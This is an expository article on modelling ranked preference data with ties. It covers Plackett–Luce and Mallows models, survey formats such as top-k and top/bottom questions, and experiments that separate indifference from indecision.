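# Ties and indifference in ranked preference data: eliciting, coding and modelling partially tied rankings

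## Rankings, ties and the two standard models for strict orders

Ranked preference data record how people order a set of items from most to least liked. Companies collect them by asking a panel to rank new products, and Irish elections produce them when voters number the candidates on a ballot. Statisticians call each person or body that ranks the items an assessor. They usually want a single ranking that summarises the group and a measure of how far individual assessors depart from it. Most of the standard theory assumes that every assessor supplies a complete order with no ties, but many assessors don't have such an order.

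Suppose a researcher asks a respondent to rank ten kinds of sushi. The respondent puts fatty tuna first, tuna second, sea urchin third, egg ninth and cucumber roll last. She places shrimp, sea eel, squid, salmon roe and tuna roll in between but has no order for them. The researcher could insist on a complete ranking, but the respondent might not give the same one again next week. Piancastelli and Friel (2024), in *Clustered Mallows Model*, expect such answers when the list of items is long, and call the format top/bottom elicitation.

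### One notation for full and partial answers

A strict ranking is an order in which no two items share a place. A tied ranking is an ordered list of groups, and items in the same group share a place. Mathematicians also call it a weak order or a bucket order. Lebanon and Mao (2008), in *Non-Parametric Modeling of Partially Ranked Data*, write both kinds in the same way, with a vertical bar between places and a comma between items that share one. The sushi answer becomes:

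fatty tuna | tuna | sea urchin | shrimp, sea eel, squid, salmon roe, tuna roll | egg | cucumber roll

The tie pattern is the list of group sizes from top to bottom, here (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1). A strict ranking of ten items has ten groups of one. A top-k ranking, which orders only the k best items, ends in one large group, and a top/bottom ranking has its large group in the middle. The notation also covers coarser answers, such as sorting items into liked, neutral and disliked.

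Each tied ranking leaves some strict rankings open. These are its compatible orders, the strict rankings that agree with everything the assessor stated. The sushi answer has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them, one for each way to arrange the middle five. For ten items the arithmetic runs as follows:

| What the assessor gives | Tie pattern | Different answers possible | Compatible orders per answer |
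|---|---|---|---|
| Full strict ranking | ten groups of 1 | 3,628,800 | 1 |
| Best three and worst two, in order | (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1) | 30,240 | 120 |
| Three liked, five neutral, two disliked | (3, 5, 2) | 2,520 | 1,440 |
| Best three, in order | (1, 1, 1, 7) | 720 | 5,040 |
| Best and worst only | (1, 8, 1) | 90 | 40,320 |
| Favourite only | (1, 9) | 10 | 362,880 |

The last two numbers in every row multiply to 3,628,800, so the fourth column measures how much of the full order each format leaves undetermined.

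With three items, a top-2 ranking already fixes the third place. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (2024) points out that a model should therefore give the top-2 answer and the full ranking the same probability. Bar notation writes both as a | b | c, so they cannot be given different probabilities.

The notation also cannot represent every partial set of preferences. If someone compares four items and reports only that she prefers 2 to 1 and 3 to 4, her answer is not a tied ranking. Piancastelli and Friel count six orders compatible with it, but no arrangement of bars and commas describes exactly those six. She has not ranked item 3 against item 1 or item 2, so a tied ranking would have to put all three in the same place, even though she prefers 2 to 1.

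The meaning of a comma also varies between authors. Lebanon and Mao use it when the order within the group is unknown. Other authors use it for indifference, the judgement that two items are equally good.

### How many answers are possible

Ties enlarge the set of possible answers a great deal. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, give the number of tied rankings of n items as

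$$\sum_{b=1}^{n} b!\,S(n,b),$$

where S(n, b) is the number of ways to split n items into b non-empty groups, and b! is the number of ways to put those groups in order. Three items can form one group in one way. They can form two groups in three ways, each with two possible orders, which adds six. Three separate items add the six strict rankings, for a total of 13. For five items the sum is 1 + 30 + 150 + 240 + 120 = 541, and only the last term counts strict rankings.

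Ten items have 3,628,800 strict rankings and 102,247,563 rankings when ties are allowed, about 28 times as many (*Fubini numbers*, On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences). The number of tie patterns grows more slowly. With ten items in a row, each of the nine gaps marks either a tie or a change in rank, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (Henderson, 2022) states the general rule as 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns for n items.

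Analysts need a model when the number of possible orders is large. With four items, simple tallies may be enough. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes a Netflix data set of 1,256 rankings of four items in which all 24 possible orders occur. It also describes a survey of ten kinds of sushi in which the 5,000 rankings include 4,926 different orders. With so few repeats, the observed frequency of an order is nearly useless as an estimate of its probability. A model replaces the millions of unknown probabilities with a handful of parameters.

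The two main models are Plackett–Luce and Mallows, and both cover only strict rankings. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes Plackett–Luce as a widely adopted model based on hidden utilities, and Mallows as the most prominent model based on distances.

### Plackett–Luce: repeated choice of the best remaining item

It is easiest to begin with two items. Give each item i a positive number w_i, its worth (many papers say "strength"). In the Bradley–Terry model the probability that an assessor prefers a to b is

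$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\frac{w_a}{w_a+w_b}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives item a a probability of w_a / (w_a + w_b) of being preferred to item b, where w_a and w_b are the items' worths. The probability of the opposite preference is w_b / (w_a + w_b). These probabilities add up to one, so the model gives the outcome "equally good" a probability of zero. Zermelo published the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

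The step from pairs to longer lists rests on an assumption that Luce published in 1959, his choice axiom: the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. It follows that an assessor picks item i from any set with probability equal to its worth divided by the total worth of the set. Turner and colleagues then treat a ranking as a series of such choices. The assessor picks the best of all the items, removes it, picks the best of those that remain, and carries on until one is left. For items in the order i₁, i₂, …, iₙ the Plackett–Luce probability is

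$$P(i_1 \mid i_2 \mid \dots \mid i_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{w_{i_j}}{w_{i_j}+w_{i_{j+1}}+\dots+w_{i_n}}.$$

(The bars separate places, as before, and do not mean conditional probability.) Only ratios of worths matter, since multiplying every worth by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If three items a, b and c have worths 3, 2 and 1, the assessor picks a first with probability 3/6, then picks b over c with probability 2/3. The ranking a | b | c therefore has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/6 for a | c | b, 1/4 for b | a | c, 1/12 for b | c | a, 1/10 for c | a | b and 1/15 for c | b | a. These six probabilities add up to one, so each of the seven tied rankings of three items has probability zero.

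Henderson explains the absence of ties using an equivalent description of the model, which can be pictured as a race. Each item's finishing time is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/w, and the ranking is the order of arrival. Because these times are continuous, the probability that two items tie is zero, even if their worths are equal. If a and b both have worth 3, the model predicts that half of the assessors rank a ahead of b, half rank b ahead of a, and none ties them.

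A top-k ranking does have a positive probability, which is found by stopping the product after k choices. For the worths above, the answer a | b, c has probability 1/2, which equals the sum of the probabilities of its two compatible orders, 1/3 + 1/6. This is the probability that a comes first, with the assessor's order for b and c left unrecorded, not the probability that she finds b and c equally good.

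### Mallows: probability that falls with distance

The Mallows model, from 1957, starts from a consensus ranking, the single ranking that describes the group, and makes an answer less probable the further it is from that consensus. The usual measure is the Kendall distance, the number of item pairs that two strict rankings put in opposite order. This equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other. The distance between a | b | c and b | c | a is 2, because a is ahead of both b and c in the first ranking and behind both in the second, while b is ahead of c in both rankings. With ten items, the distance ranges from 0 to 45.

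Write ρ for the consensus, r for an assessor's ranking and d(r, ρ) for the distance between them. The probability of r is

$$P(r)=\frac{e^{-\alpha\, d(r,\rho)}}{\psi(\alpha)},$$

where α is a positive number that sets how tightly the answers cluster around ρ. When α is close to zero, all orders are about equally likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one, and for the Kendall distance Lebanon and Mao give it in closed form:

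$$\psi(\alpha)=(1+e^{-\alpha})(1+e^{-\alpha}+e^{-2\alpha})\cdots(1+e^{-\alpha}+\dots+e^{-(n-1)\alpha}).$$

Let the consensus be a | b | c and let e^(−α) = 1/2, so that α is about 0.69 and each additional disagreement halves a ranking's probability. The denominator is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, so the consensus order has probability 1/2.625, or 8/21. The two rankings at distance 1 have probability 4/21 each, the two at distance 2 have 2/21 each, and the full reversal has 1/21. Again, the probabilities of the six strict rankings sum to 1, leaving none for rankings with ties.

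Published values of α may not be directly comparable, because papers scale it differently. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) uses α/n where the formula above has α, so for ten items its α of 5 corresponds to 0.5 here. The paper also allows other distances, some of which have no convenient formula for the denominator.

The Mallows model excludes ties more thoroughly than Plackett–Luce, because both the rankings it assigns probabilities to and its consensus ranking must be strict. With the Kendall distance and a single α, it also cannot place one pair of neighbours in the consensus closer together than another, which matters when two items are nearly level. Exchanging two such neighbours in any answer changes the distance by exactly one, wherever the other items stand, so the probability that an assessor agrees with the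 consensus about the pair is always 1/(1 + e^(−α)). In the example, this is 2/3 both for a over b and for b over c. The Plackett–Luce worths gave 3/5 and 2/3, and could have brought the first as close to 1/2 as needed to fit the data.

### A tie in an answer and a tie in the consensus

So far "tie" has mostly meant something that one assessor reports. Analysts also use the word for two items that share a place in the ranking they estimate for the whole group, and either kind of tie can occur without the other. Take 100 assessors, and two items:

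- 70 answer tuna | squid, 25 answer tuna, squid (a tie), and 5 answer squid | tuna. A quarter of the answers contain a tie, and the group still ranks tuna first.
- 51 answer tuna | squid and 49 answer squid | tuna. No answer contains a tie, yet an analyst might well report the group's ranking as tuna, squid.

Whether the analyst reports a tie in the second case depends on the method. Romano and colleagues compare two methods on the same 51-to-49 split. The optimal bucket order is the ranking, with ties allowed, that best matches the fraction of assessors who prefer each item to each other one. Since 0.51 is much closer to one half than to one, this method ties the pair. The median ranking, which minimises the total distance to the assessors' own rankings, puts the majority's choice ahead. They also show that when every assessor gives a strict ranking, at least one of the best medians is strict,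 so an analyst using the median ranking never needs a tie, however close the vote. If a median contains a tied group, putting its items in some order and in the reverse order changes the total distance by opposite amounts, so at least one of the two orders does as well as the tie.

The sushi survey contains such cases. Piancastelli and Friel look at 280 respondents who grew up mainly in Tohoku, a region of northern Japan, and who each ranked all ten kinds of sushi without ties. Fatty tuna is the clear favourite and cucumber roll the clear last choice, but tuna roll and squid split the respondents about 51% to 49%, or roughly 143 people to 137. Sea urchin and sea eel split them about 52% to 48%, as do sea eel and salmon roe. A standard Mallows consensus must put one item of each pair ahead. Piancastelli and Friel keep the individual rankings strict but let the consensus contain ties, so a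 tie pattern such as (1, 8, 1) can describe a group with a shared favourite, a shared last choice and no common order among the eight items in between.

Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry models can also represent a consensus tie by giving two items the same worth. Ordinary fitting almost never produces exactly equal estimates, so the analyst has to build that possibility into the model. Pearce and Erosheva's Rank-Clustered Bradley–Terry–Luce model does so by letting several items share one worth, as *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) describes. Even when items have equal worth, the model predicts a strict answer from every assessor.

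A consensus tie is also weaker evidence that individual people are indifferent than it may look. If half of the Tohoku respondents loved squid and disliked tuna roll, and the other half felt the reverse, the count for that pair would come out about even, just as it would if nobody cared which came first.

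## Choosing what to ask: full ranking, top items, or top and bottom

An even split between squid and tuna roll is hard to interpret partly because the sushi survey allowed no ties. Someone with no preference between the two still had to rank one above the other, and no model can later distinguish her answer from that of someone with a firm preference. So before choosing a question, it helps to know how much of a list people can really put in order.

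### How much of a list people can rank

Economists often fit full rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which they call the rank-ordered logit. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, warn that complete rankings can bias the estimates substantially when some respondents are unable to produce one. Their model divides respondents into hidden classes. A person in class k chooses her first k items as Plackett–Luce describes and puts the rest in random order. With six items, the probability of her answer is

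$$P_k(r)=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{w_{i_j}}{w_{i_j}+\dots+w_{i_6}}\right)\times\frac{1}{(6-k)!}.$$

In class 0 all 720 orders are equally likely, and in class 5 the formula gives the ordinary Plackett–Luce probability. The analyst doesn't know in advance who belongs to which class, and so estimates the class sizes together with the worths.

The data came from 91 Dutch students who ranked six gaming platforms, among them the PC, the PlayStation and the Game Boy. Milanović (2017), in *Customers' ranking inabilities in optimizing customer journeys*, a thesis that Fok supervised, re-estimated the model on those rankings and on a new survey of 122 people, whose list included the smartphone. Adding up the estimated classes gives the share of respondents who could fill at least a given number of places:

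| Places filled deliberately | 91 students, 2007 | 122 respondents, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 77% | 68% |
| Top two | 56% | 51% |
| Top three | 50% | 35% |
| Top four | 43% | 32% |
| All six | 43% | 2% |

On these estimates, 23% of the first group and 32% of the second could not reliably name even a favourite. Unfamiliarity with the platforms is a likely reason. In 2007, 88% of the students owned a PC, but at most 32% owned any one of the other platforms, so many were ranking machines they may hardly have used.

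Requiring a full ranking also changed the results. The 2007 estimates from first choices alone imply that owning a platform multiplies its worth by about 5.9. The full rankings give 2.6, and the class model gives 5.6. Random answers in the lower places would produce this pattern, because they make ownership look less important than it is. Fok and colleagues also say their model is more precise than one based on first choices, but the standard error of the ownership coefficient fell only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37.

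I would not lean heavily on the exact percentages.

Both samples are small. A simpler model with only classes 0, 1 and 5 fitted the 2007 data about as well, but put 52% of students, instead of 43%, in the class that could rank everything. Unusual tastes can also look like random answers, because the model gives everyone with the same characteristics the same worths. A student who sincerely prefers an unpopular console therefore looks much like one who is guessing. Vijfwinkel (2017), in *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data*, compared models of differing ability with models of differing taste and found that they led to conflicting conclusions, both in simulations and on real data.

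The analyst also cannot easily tell which individuals were guessing. Milanović tried to predict each person's class from weekly hours of gaming. In 2007, students assigned to the class that could rank everything played 5.6 hours a week, while those assigned to the class that could rank nothing played almost none. In 2017 the difference disappeared (3.8 hours for people who could rank four platforms, 4.1 for those who could rank none). It seems better to let respondents show where their order stops than to infer it later.

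The class model also assumes that people who know only part of their ranking know the top part. It has no class for someone who knows only her favourite and least favourite, so these surveys don't show how well people know the bottom of their lists.

### Whether the lower places are noisier

Researchers have doubted the reliability of the lower places in rankings since at least 1982. An analyst can fit Plackett–Luce to first choices only, then to the top two places, the top three, and so on. If the model is right, each fit estimates the same coefficients, and the deeper fits are more precise. Yan and Yoo (2014) review earlier evidence on this in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*. Chapman and Staelin found in 1982 that the estimates often change with depth. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered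 data*, observed that they often shrink steadily towards zero, as if respondents were less certain about items they liked less. Ben-Akiva and colleagues tested for the same kind of inconsistency in 1992. Researchers usually concluded that ranking several items is hard and that people do it less carefully further down.

Yan and Yoo show that the same shrinkage can appear even when people report their preferences without error. In one of their examples, each person's liking for an item is a fixed average plus a random amount. Out of every 96 people, 64 put a first, 25 put b first and 7 put c first. With those numbers as worths, Plackett–Luce predicts that 64/71, or 90%, of the people who put b first will put a ahead of c. The true share is 20 out of 25, or 80%.

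The gap comes from the shape of the random part, which in this example is uniform. If a has lost to b, the person probably likes a less than most people do, so a's lead over c is smaller than usual. Plackett–Luce excludes this effect. In Henderson's description of the model as a race, the finishing times are exponential, so b finishing first does not change the odds that a will beat c. An analyst who expects 90% and finds 80% may well attribute the gap to the respondents instead of the model.

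Yan and Yoo simulated samples of 500 people who ranked five items, with normally distributed random parts. Estimates of a coefficient whose true value was 1 averaged 1.10 from first choices, 1.00 from the top two places, 0.94 from the top three and 0.90 from full rankings. The standard test rejected consistency in 95% of samples, although every simulated person was consistent. When the random parts had the distribution that Plackett–Luce requires, the test rejected consistency in 5% of samples, the expected rate.

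Part of the gaming result could be an artefact of this sort, but some real guessing looks likely. The ownership coefficient fell by 46% between first choices and full rankings in the gaming data, compared with 18% in the five-item simulations of 500 people with normal random parts and 31% with the least favourable distribution. However, the artefact grows when preferences are weak relative to the random part, and 91 students are too few to estimate the coefficient very precisely. The class model also uses the Plackett–Luce formula, so it may class some people as guessers because the formula describes them badly. Having the same people rank the same items twice would give more direct evidence.

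### What an answer settles

If we ignore guessing, we can compare the formats by how many pairs of items each one puts in order. Ten items form 45 pairs. Picking the best item settles 9 of them, and the next pick settles 8 more, whether it is the best or the worst of the remaining items. Picking the best and worst settles 9 + 8 = 17 pairs, ranking the top three settles 9 + 8 + 7 = 24, and ranking the top three and bottom two settles 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 35.

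| What the assessor gives | Pairs settled, out of 45 | Possible answers | Equivalent yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 9 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Best and worst | 17 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Best two, in order | 17 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Best three, in order | 24 | 720 | 9.5 |
| Three liked, five neutral, two disliked | 31 | 2,520 | 11.3 |
| Best three and worst two, in order | 35 | 30,240 | 14.9 |
| Best five, in order | 35 | 30,240 | 14.9 |
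| Full strict ranking | 45 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. It corrects for overlap between pairs, because once an assessor has put a ahead of b and b ahead of c, the order of a and c adds nothing new. By this measure, the best three and worst two give 68% of the information in a full ranking, compared with 78% when counting pairs.

A top-5 answer and a top-3, bottom-2 answer settle the same number of pairs. The choice between them therefore depends on whether people know their fourth and fifth favourites better than their two least favourites, and whether the analyst needs to know what people dislike. Sorting items into three groups settles more pairs than an ordered top three, without asking the assessor to rank items within a group.

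### Why a guess costs more than a blank

A full ranking of ten items orders ten more pairs than a ranking of only the best three and worst two. All ten pairs are among the middle five items, where the assessor is most likely to be guessing, and her guesses make the data worse than if those items were left unranked.

Suppose that 30% of respondents have no view on a and b and answer at random, and that 70% of the rest prefer a. The share who put a first is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64, so the lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 14. Detecting the smaller lead equally clearly takes about (20/14)² = 2.04 times as many respondents as it would if everyone had a view. If the people without a view had left the pair blank, it would take only 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many, enough to replace the missing answers.

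The calculation assumes that guesses split evenly, but they may not. Milanović notes that respondents who run out of preferences sometimes copy the order on the screen, and *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* describes a related habit of following a geometric pattern on the answer grid. If the list shows b above a and all 30% copy it, the share who put a first falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a majority appears to prefer b. Shuffling the list separately for each respondent prevents such reversals, but guessing still shrinks a's lead.

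Analysts can try to correct for guessing. The R package *rankingQ* (CRAN, 2026) implements a method by Atsusaka and Kim that uses an anchor question, a ranking task with a known right answer. One such task is to order a mouse, a cat, a horse and an elephant by size. There are 24 possible orders, so one guesser in 24 gets it right by luck. If 71% of respondents answer correctly, about 30% are guessing, since 0.70 + 0.30/24 is roughly 0.71. If guessers split evenly, the true share behind the observed 64% is (0.64 − 0.3 × 0.5)/0.7 = 0.70.

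The correction works if the same proportion of people guess in both questions. An anchor question is good at catching people who aren't paying attention. But an attentive respondent can know that a horse is bigger than a cat and still have no preference between squid and tuna roll, and the correction wouldn't account for her guess.

### Five ways to ask

A full ranking is less work than its reputation suggests, at least in time. Nair, Bhat and colleagues attribute the habit of asking only for a favourite to the belief that ranking is a mental burden. The research firm MeasuringU analysed its own surveys in *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?* and found that each additional item added about 4.3 seconds. Respondents were also about 20 seconds faster on their second ranking task, which the firm attributes to learning, possibly combined with fatigue.

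Respondents who finish quickly may not be comparing the items carefully. Sorting 20 items can require at least 62 comparisons, against 22 for ten items, yet by this estimate the longer list takes only about 43 seconds more, or roughly a second for each extra comparison. A full ranking suits a short list of familiar items. With a long or unfamiliar list, every respondent still gives a complete order, but the analyst cannot tell which parts reflect real preferences.

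Top-k questions ask only about each respondent's k favourite items, so nobody has to order the middle of the list. They are common in elections, where, as Ayadi et al. describe, an authority can collect every voter's k favourites at once and compute a winner without having to ask voters again. A fixed k may be too large for some people, as a top three was for half of the students in 2007 and about two-thirds of the 2017 respondents. If most people agree on the favourites, hardly anyone provides information about the order of the remaining items.

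Bentert and Skowron, in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, compare top-k ballots with ballots on which each voter ranks a random subset of the candidates. Random subsets avoid the second problem. Ranking five random candidates out of ten settles only 10 pairs per person, but every pair, including those at the bottom, is compared by 2 voters in 9 on average. But many voters then have to rank candidates they know little about.

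A top/bottom question adds the least-liked items. *Campaigns for Lazy Voters* (Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues) studies ballots in which a voter ranks some of her top candidates, possibly some of her bottom ones, and is indifferent among the others. A ballot that ranks only the worst two of ten candidates has the tie pattern (8, 1, 1). A doubly truncated ballot ranks candidates at both ends and leaves the middle ones unranked.

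Elections that accept such ballots need a way to score the candidates in the unranked middle. The Borda count, for example, gives 9 points for first place among ten candidates, 8 for second, and so on down to 0. Places four to eight are worth 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, so each of the five middle candidates could receive the average, 4. Giving them 0 points instead would tie them with the voter's last choice. It would also reward a candidate who persuaded supporters to list nobody else, since the other candidates would then get no points from those supporters. *Campaigns for lazy voters* examines how hard it is to plan campaigns that exploit such ways of scoring incomplete rankings.

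The main risk of a top/bottom question in a survey is that a respondent may put an item last either because she dislikes it or because she has never heard of it. Letting her mark unfamiliar items before ranking would separate these two reasons but would add a task.

Best-worst choice, or best-worst scaling, asks respondents only for their best and worst items. Piancastelli and Friel link it to the idea that people recognise extremes more easily than intermediate places. Researchers can ask the question once about the whole list or repeat it on small subsets. If a screen shows four items, choosing the best and worst gives the order of five of the six pairs. Showing all 45 pairs from a list of ten items at least once takes eight or more screens, so the respondent makes at least 16 easy choices instead of one long ranking. Her answers may also contradict each other from one screen to the next.

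The analyst needs to decide how a worst choice relates to a best one. A common shortcut models a worst choice as a best choice with each worth w replaced by 1/w. For three items with worths 3, 2 and 1, this makes the weakest item the worst choice with probability 6/11 (55%), while the original Plackett–Luce model puts it last with probability 7/12 (58%). The difference is small here, but the models are not equivalent, and both will be wrong if people judge dislikes by different criteria from likes.

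Free ranking with ties lets each respondent decide how many groups to use. It is the only design of the five that can record a shared favourite, and it suits people who can order only three items as well as those who can order ten. It fails when respondents use ties to save effort. Someone who puts all ten items in one group has followed the instructions but ordered no pairs. The analyst also can't tell whether a tie means "equally good" or "no idea" unless the questionnaire includes a question about it.

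Software limits the choice of design less than it used to. The R package *MSmix* (Crispino, Mollica and Modugno, 2025) accepts rankings with gaps in any position, while many older packages handle only top-k answers. It assumes that the gaps are missing at random, which means roughly that, given the reported ranks, whether a rank is missing does not depend on its value. This assumption would be doubtful if people left blank exactly those items they found equally good.

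### The case for forcing a strict answer

A serious argument for refusing ties is that some people with a real preference will report a tie if the questionnaire allows it, because that is easier than choosing. Forcing a choice can also reveal preferences too weak for anyone to volunteer. Suppose 400 respondents each have a 55% chance of choosing the first of two items. If they all have to choose, the expected result is 220 to 180, two standard errors from an even split. If three-quarters of them report a tie, the other 100 split about 55 to 45, only one standard error from even, so the group's slight preference is much harder to detect.

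This argument holds when most respondents have at least a slight preference. Many respondents in the gaming surveys apparently had none, and requiring a full order from everyone was associated with a much smaller estimated effect of ownership. Yan and Yoo's simulations weaken that evidence, since part of the reduction may come from the model. Neither survey gave the same people versions with and without ties, which would have tested the argument directly.

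The sushi answers don't settle the matter either. The 280 respondents from Tohoku split about 54% to 46% between tuna and shrimp. That could be the kind of weak shared preference that forcing people to choose is supposed to reveal, but 280 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

On balance, forcing a strict order makes sense for single pairs and for short lists of items that everyone knows. For ten items of uneven familiarity, a top/bottom question is the safer default. It prevents most ties given just to save effort, because each respondent must still name a fixed number of items at each end, but she doesn't have to order the middle. To capture weak preferences too, a survey can add a question that shows the respondent two of her middle items, chosen at random, and asks which she would take and whether she minds which she gets. Her forced choice and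 any lack of preference are recorded in separate columns.

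## Deciding what a tie means and how to record it

Recording a lack of preference in its own column still doesn't show its cause. Suppose a respondent gives no order for squid and tuna roll. She may like them equally, or prefer one by too little to notice. She may be unable to compare them because she prefers the texture of one and the flavour of the other. She may have skipped squid because she has never tried it. Or the researcher may have asked only for her top three, so she had no chance to order the rest.

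Bar notation writes all five cases as "squid, tuna roll", but they need different entries in the data file and different models.

| Why the pair has no order | Entry in the data file | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| She finds the items equally good | "equal" | One that gives ties a probability of their own |
| She cannot perceive a difference | "no difference noticed" | One in which ties become likelier as items get closer, and need not form groups |
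| She cannot compare them | "cannot compare" | One with a separate outcome for indecision, or else leave the pair out and report how often this happens |
| She did not consider one of them | "not considered", entered against that item | A ranking of only the items she considered |
| Nobody asked her | blank, with the question and the items shown | A strict model that adds up the probabilities of the compatible orders |

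A blank is not enough to record the last case, because an item left out of a respondent's top three ranks below those three, while an item the respondent never saw could rank anywhere.

### Differences too small to notice

If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, but this need not hold for items that only seem equal. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) retells Luce's 1956 example of a row of coffee cups, where the first cup has no sugar, the second has one gram, the third has two, and so on. Luce supposed that a drinker would be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last.

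His model, the semiorder, gives each item i a value u_i and each person a threshold t. She prefers a to b only when

$$u_a-u_b>t,$$

and ties them when neither item leads by more than t. Suppose she likes sweet coffee and notices a difference only when it is more than 2 grams. She ties the cups with 0 and 2 grams, and the cups with 2 and 4 grams, but she prefers 4 grams to 0. No tied ranking can express this. The two ties would put all three cups in the same place, which contradicts her preference.

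With ten cups holding 0 to 9 grams, she ties 17 of the 45 pairs and has a preference in the other 28. Because she ties each cup with the next, a program that merges tied pairs into groups would put all ten in one group and erase all 28 preferences.

Asking about three items in pairs can produce 27 patterns of answers, since each pair has three possible outcomes. Fewer than half of them are tied rankings:

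| Pattern | How many | Can be written as ordered groups | Can come from a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tied ranking, such as a \| b, c | 13 | yes | yes |
| a over c, with b tied to both | 6 | no | yes |
| a over b and b over c, but a tied with c | 6 | no | no |
| A cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a | 2 | no | no |

For longer lists, checking every set of three items is enough, because the whole answer gives a tied ranking if each set does.

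Four items allow a further check on whether a fixed threshold t explains the ties. Suppose someone compares every pair, prefers 2 to 1 and 3 to 4, and ties the rest. Under a fixed threshold, her two preferences mean that u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₄ both exceed t, so their sum exceeds 2t. That sum also equals (u₂ − u₄) + (u₃ − u₁), so at least one of these two differences must exceed t, and she should also have preferred 2 to 4 or 3 to 1. She tied both pairs, so a fixed threshold cannot explain her ties.

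Real thresholds are less steady than this model implies. Duffy and Smith showed 113 people pairs of lines, one always 240 pixels long and the other 1 to 30 pixels shorter, and paid them according to the length of the line they chose. Everyone knew that one line was longer, so a tie could not be a sincere report that the lines were equal. Each person judged each of the 12 pairs ten times: five times they had to choose a line, and five times they could let the computer toss a coin instead.

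When the lines differed by one pixel, 49.7% of forced choices were right, no better than guessing. People chose the coin toss in only 19% of these trials, though a fixed threshold would predict a tie nearly every time, and only one person chose it all five times. The share fell gradually as the gap widened, to 8% at 13 pixels and 2% at 30. A model in which the probability of a tie declines smoothly with the difference fits this pattern better than one with a sharp cut-off. A single answer is also weak evidence of whether a person can tell two items apart.

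### Equally good or impossible to compare

Economists call a person's preferences incomplete when she cannot rank some pairs of options, even as equal. Aumann studied such preferences in 1962. Incompleteness differs from indifference in how a small improvement to one option affects the choice. Someone choosing between a £20 bookshop voucher and a £20 restaurant voucher may find them equally good, in which case an extra £1 on the bookshop voucher should decide her choice. If she can't weigh books against an evening out, the extra £1 may not help.

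A threshold complicates this test. Suppose she notices only gaps worth more than £2, and the restaurant voucher is worth £1.50 more to her than the bookshop voucher. Adding a £3 bonus to the bookshop voucher puts it only £1.50 ahead, so she still reports a tie. Adding the same bonus to the restaurant voucher puts it £4.50 ahead and breaks the tie. The two leads always add up to twice the bonus, so if she can compare the vouchers, a bonus above her threshold must break the tie when added to at least one of them. If such a bonus breaks the tie in neither case, she probably cannot compare them.

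*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) proposed a way to use ordinary choices to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. Suppose a diner would take either squid or tuna roll when those are the only options. The restaurant then adds salmon roe, which she prefers to squid but cannot compare with tuna roll. She would now take tuna roll or salmon roe, but not squid. If she had considered squid and tuna roll equally good, she would have preferred salmon roe to both.

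The test has limits. A threshold can produce the same pattern, as when the coffee drinker ties 0 grams with 2 but prefers 4 grams to 0 and not to 2. Gerasimou (2021) adds in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* that a person who always treats two items alike may still be unable to compare them.

Gerasimou also ran an experiment, with 273 people in the final analysis. Participants saw 50 menus, each containing two to four of six gift-card bundles worth £20 each, and could choose as many bundles from each menu as they liked. He drew one menu at random for payment. Anyone who had chosen everything on it received a random bundle. The others made a final choice, and lost £1.20 of a £2.40 cash payment if it contradicted their earlier answer.

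About half of the participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now", at a cost of 30p if that menu came up. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, because any of the bundles would do. For menus of two bundles, the answers were:

| Answer | Could put off the choice (135 people) | Had to choose (138 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One bundle | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| Both bundles | 13.5% | 16.2% |
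| Not choosing now | 12.0% | not offered |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, removing the third answer turned about nine of those twelve percentage points into apparent preferences and three into apparent ties. A survey without a "cannot say" option would therefore record most indecision as strict preference. Across all menus, people took everything in 6.9% of their answers when they could delay and 8.5% when they could not.

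People do not seem to have delayed simply to skip the question. They took about 6 seconds to put off a choice between two bundles and 13 seconds with four, and the option to delay was always at the bottom of the list. But Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions* that people may also delay because their preferences are unstable or because they want to keep their options open.

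Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's 50 decisions. In the summary of Gerasimou (2026), *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, 33% of people were closest to complete preferences, 22% were closest to incomplete ones, and the remaining 45% fitted neither well. In the earlier analysis, which allowed up to ten deviating decisions per person, 57 people had incomplete preferences, and 36 of them showed both indifference and indecision, on different pairs.

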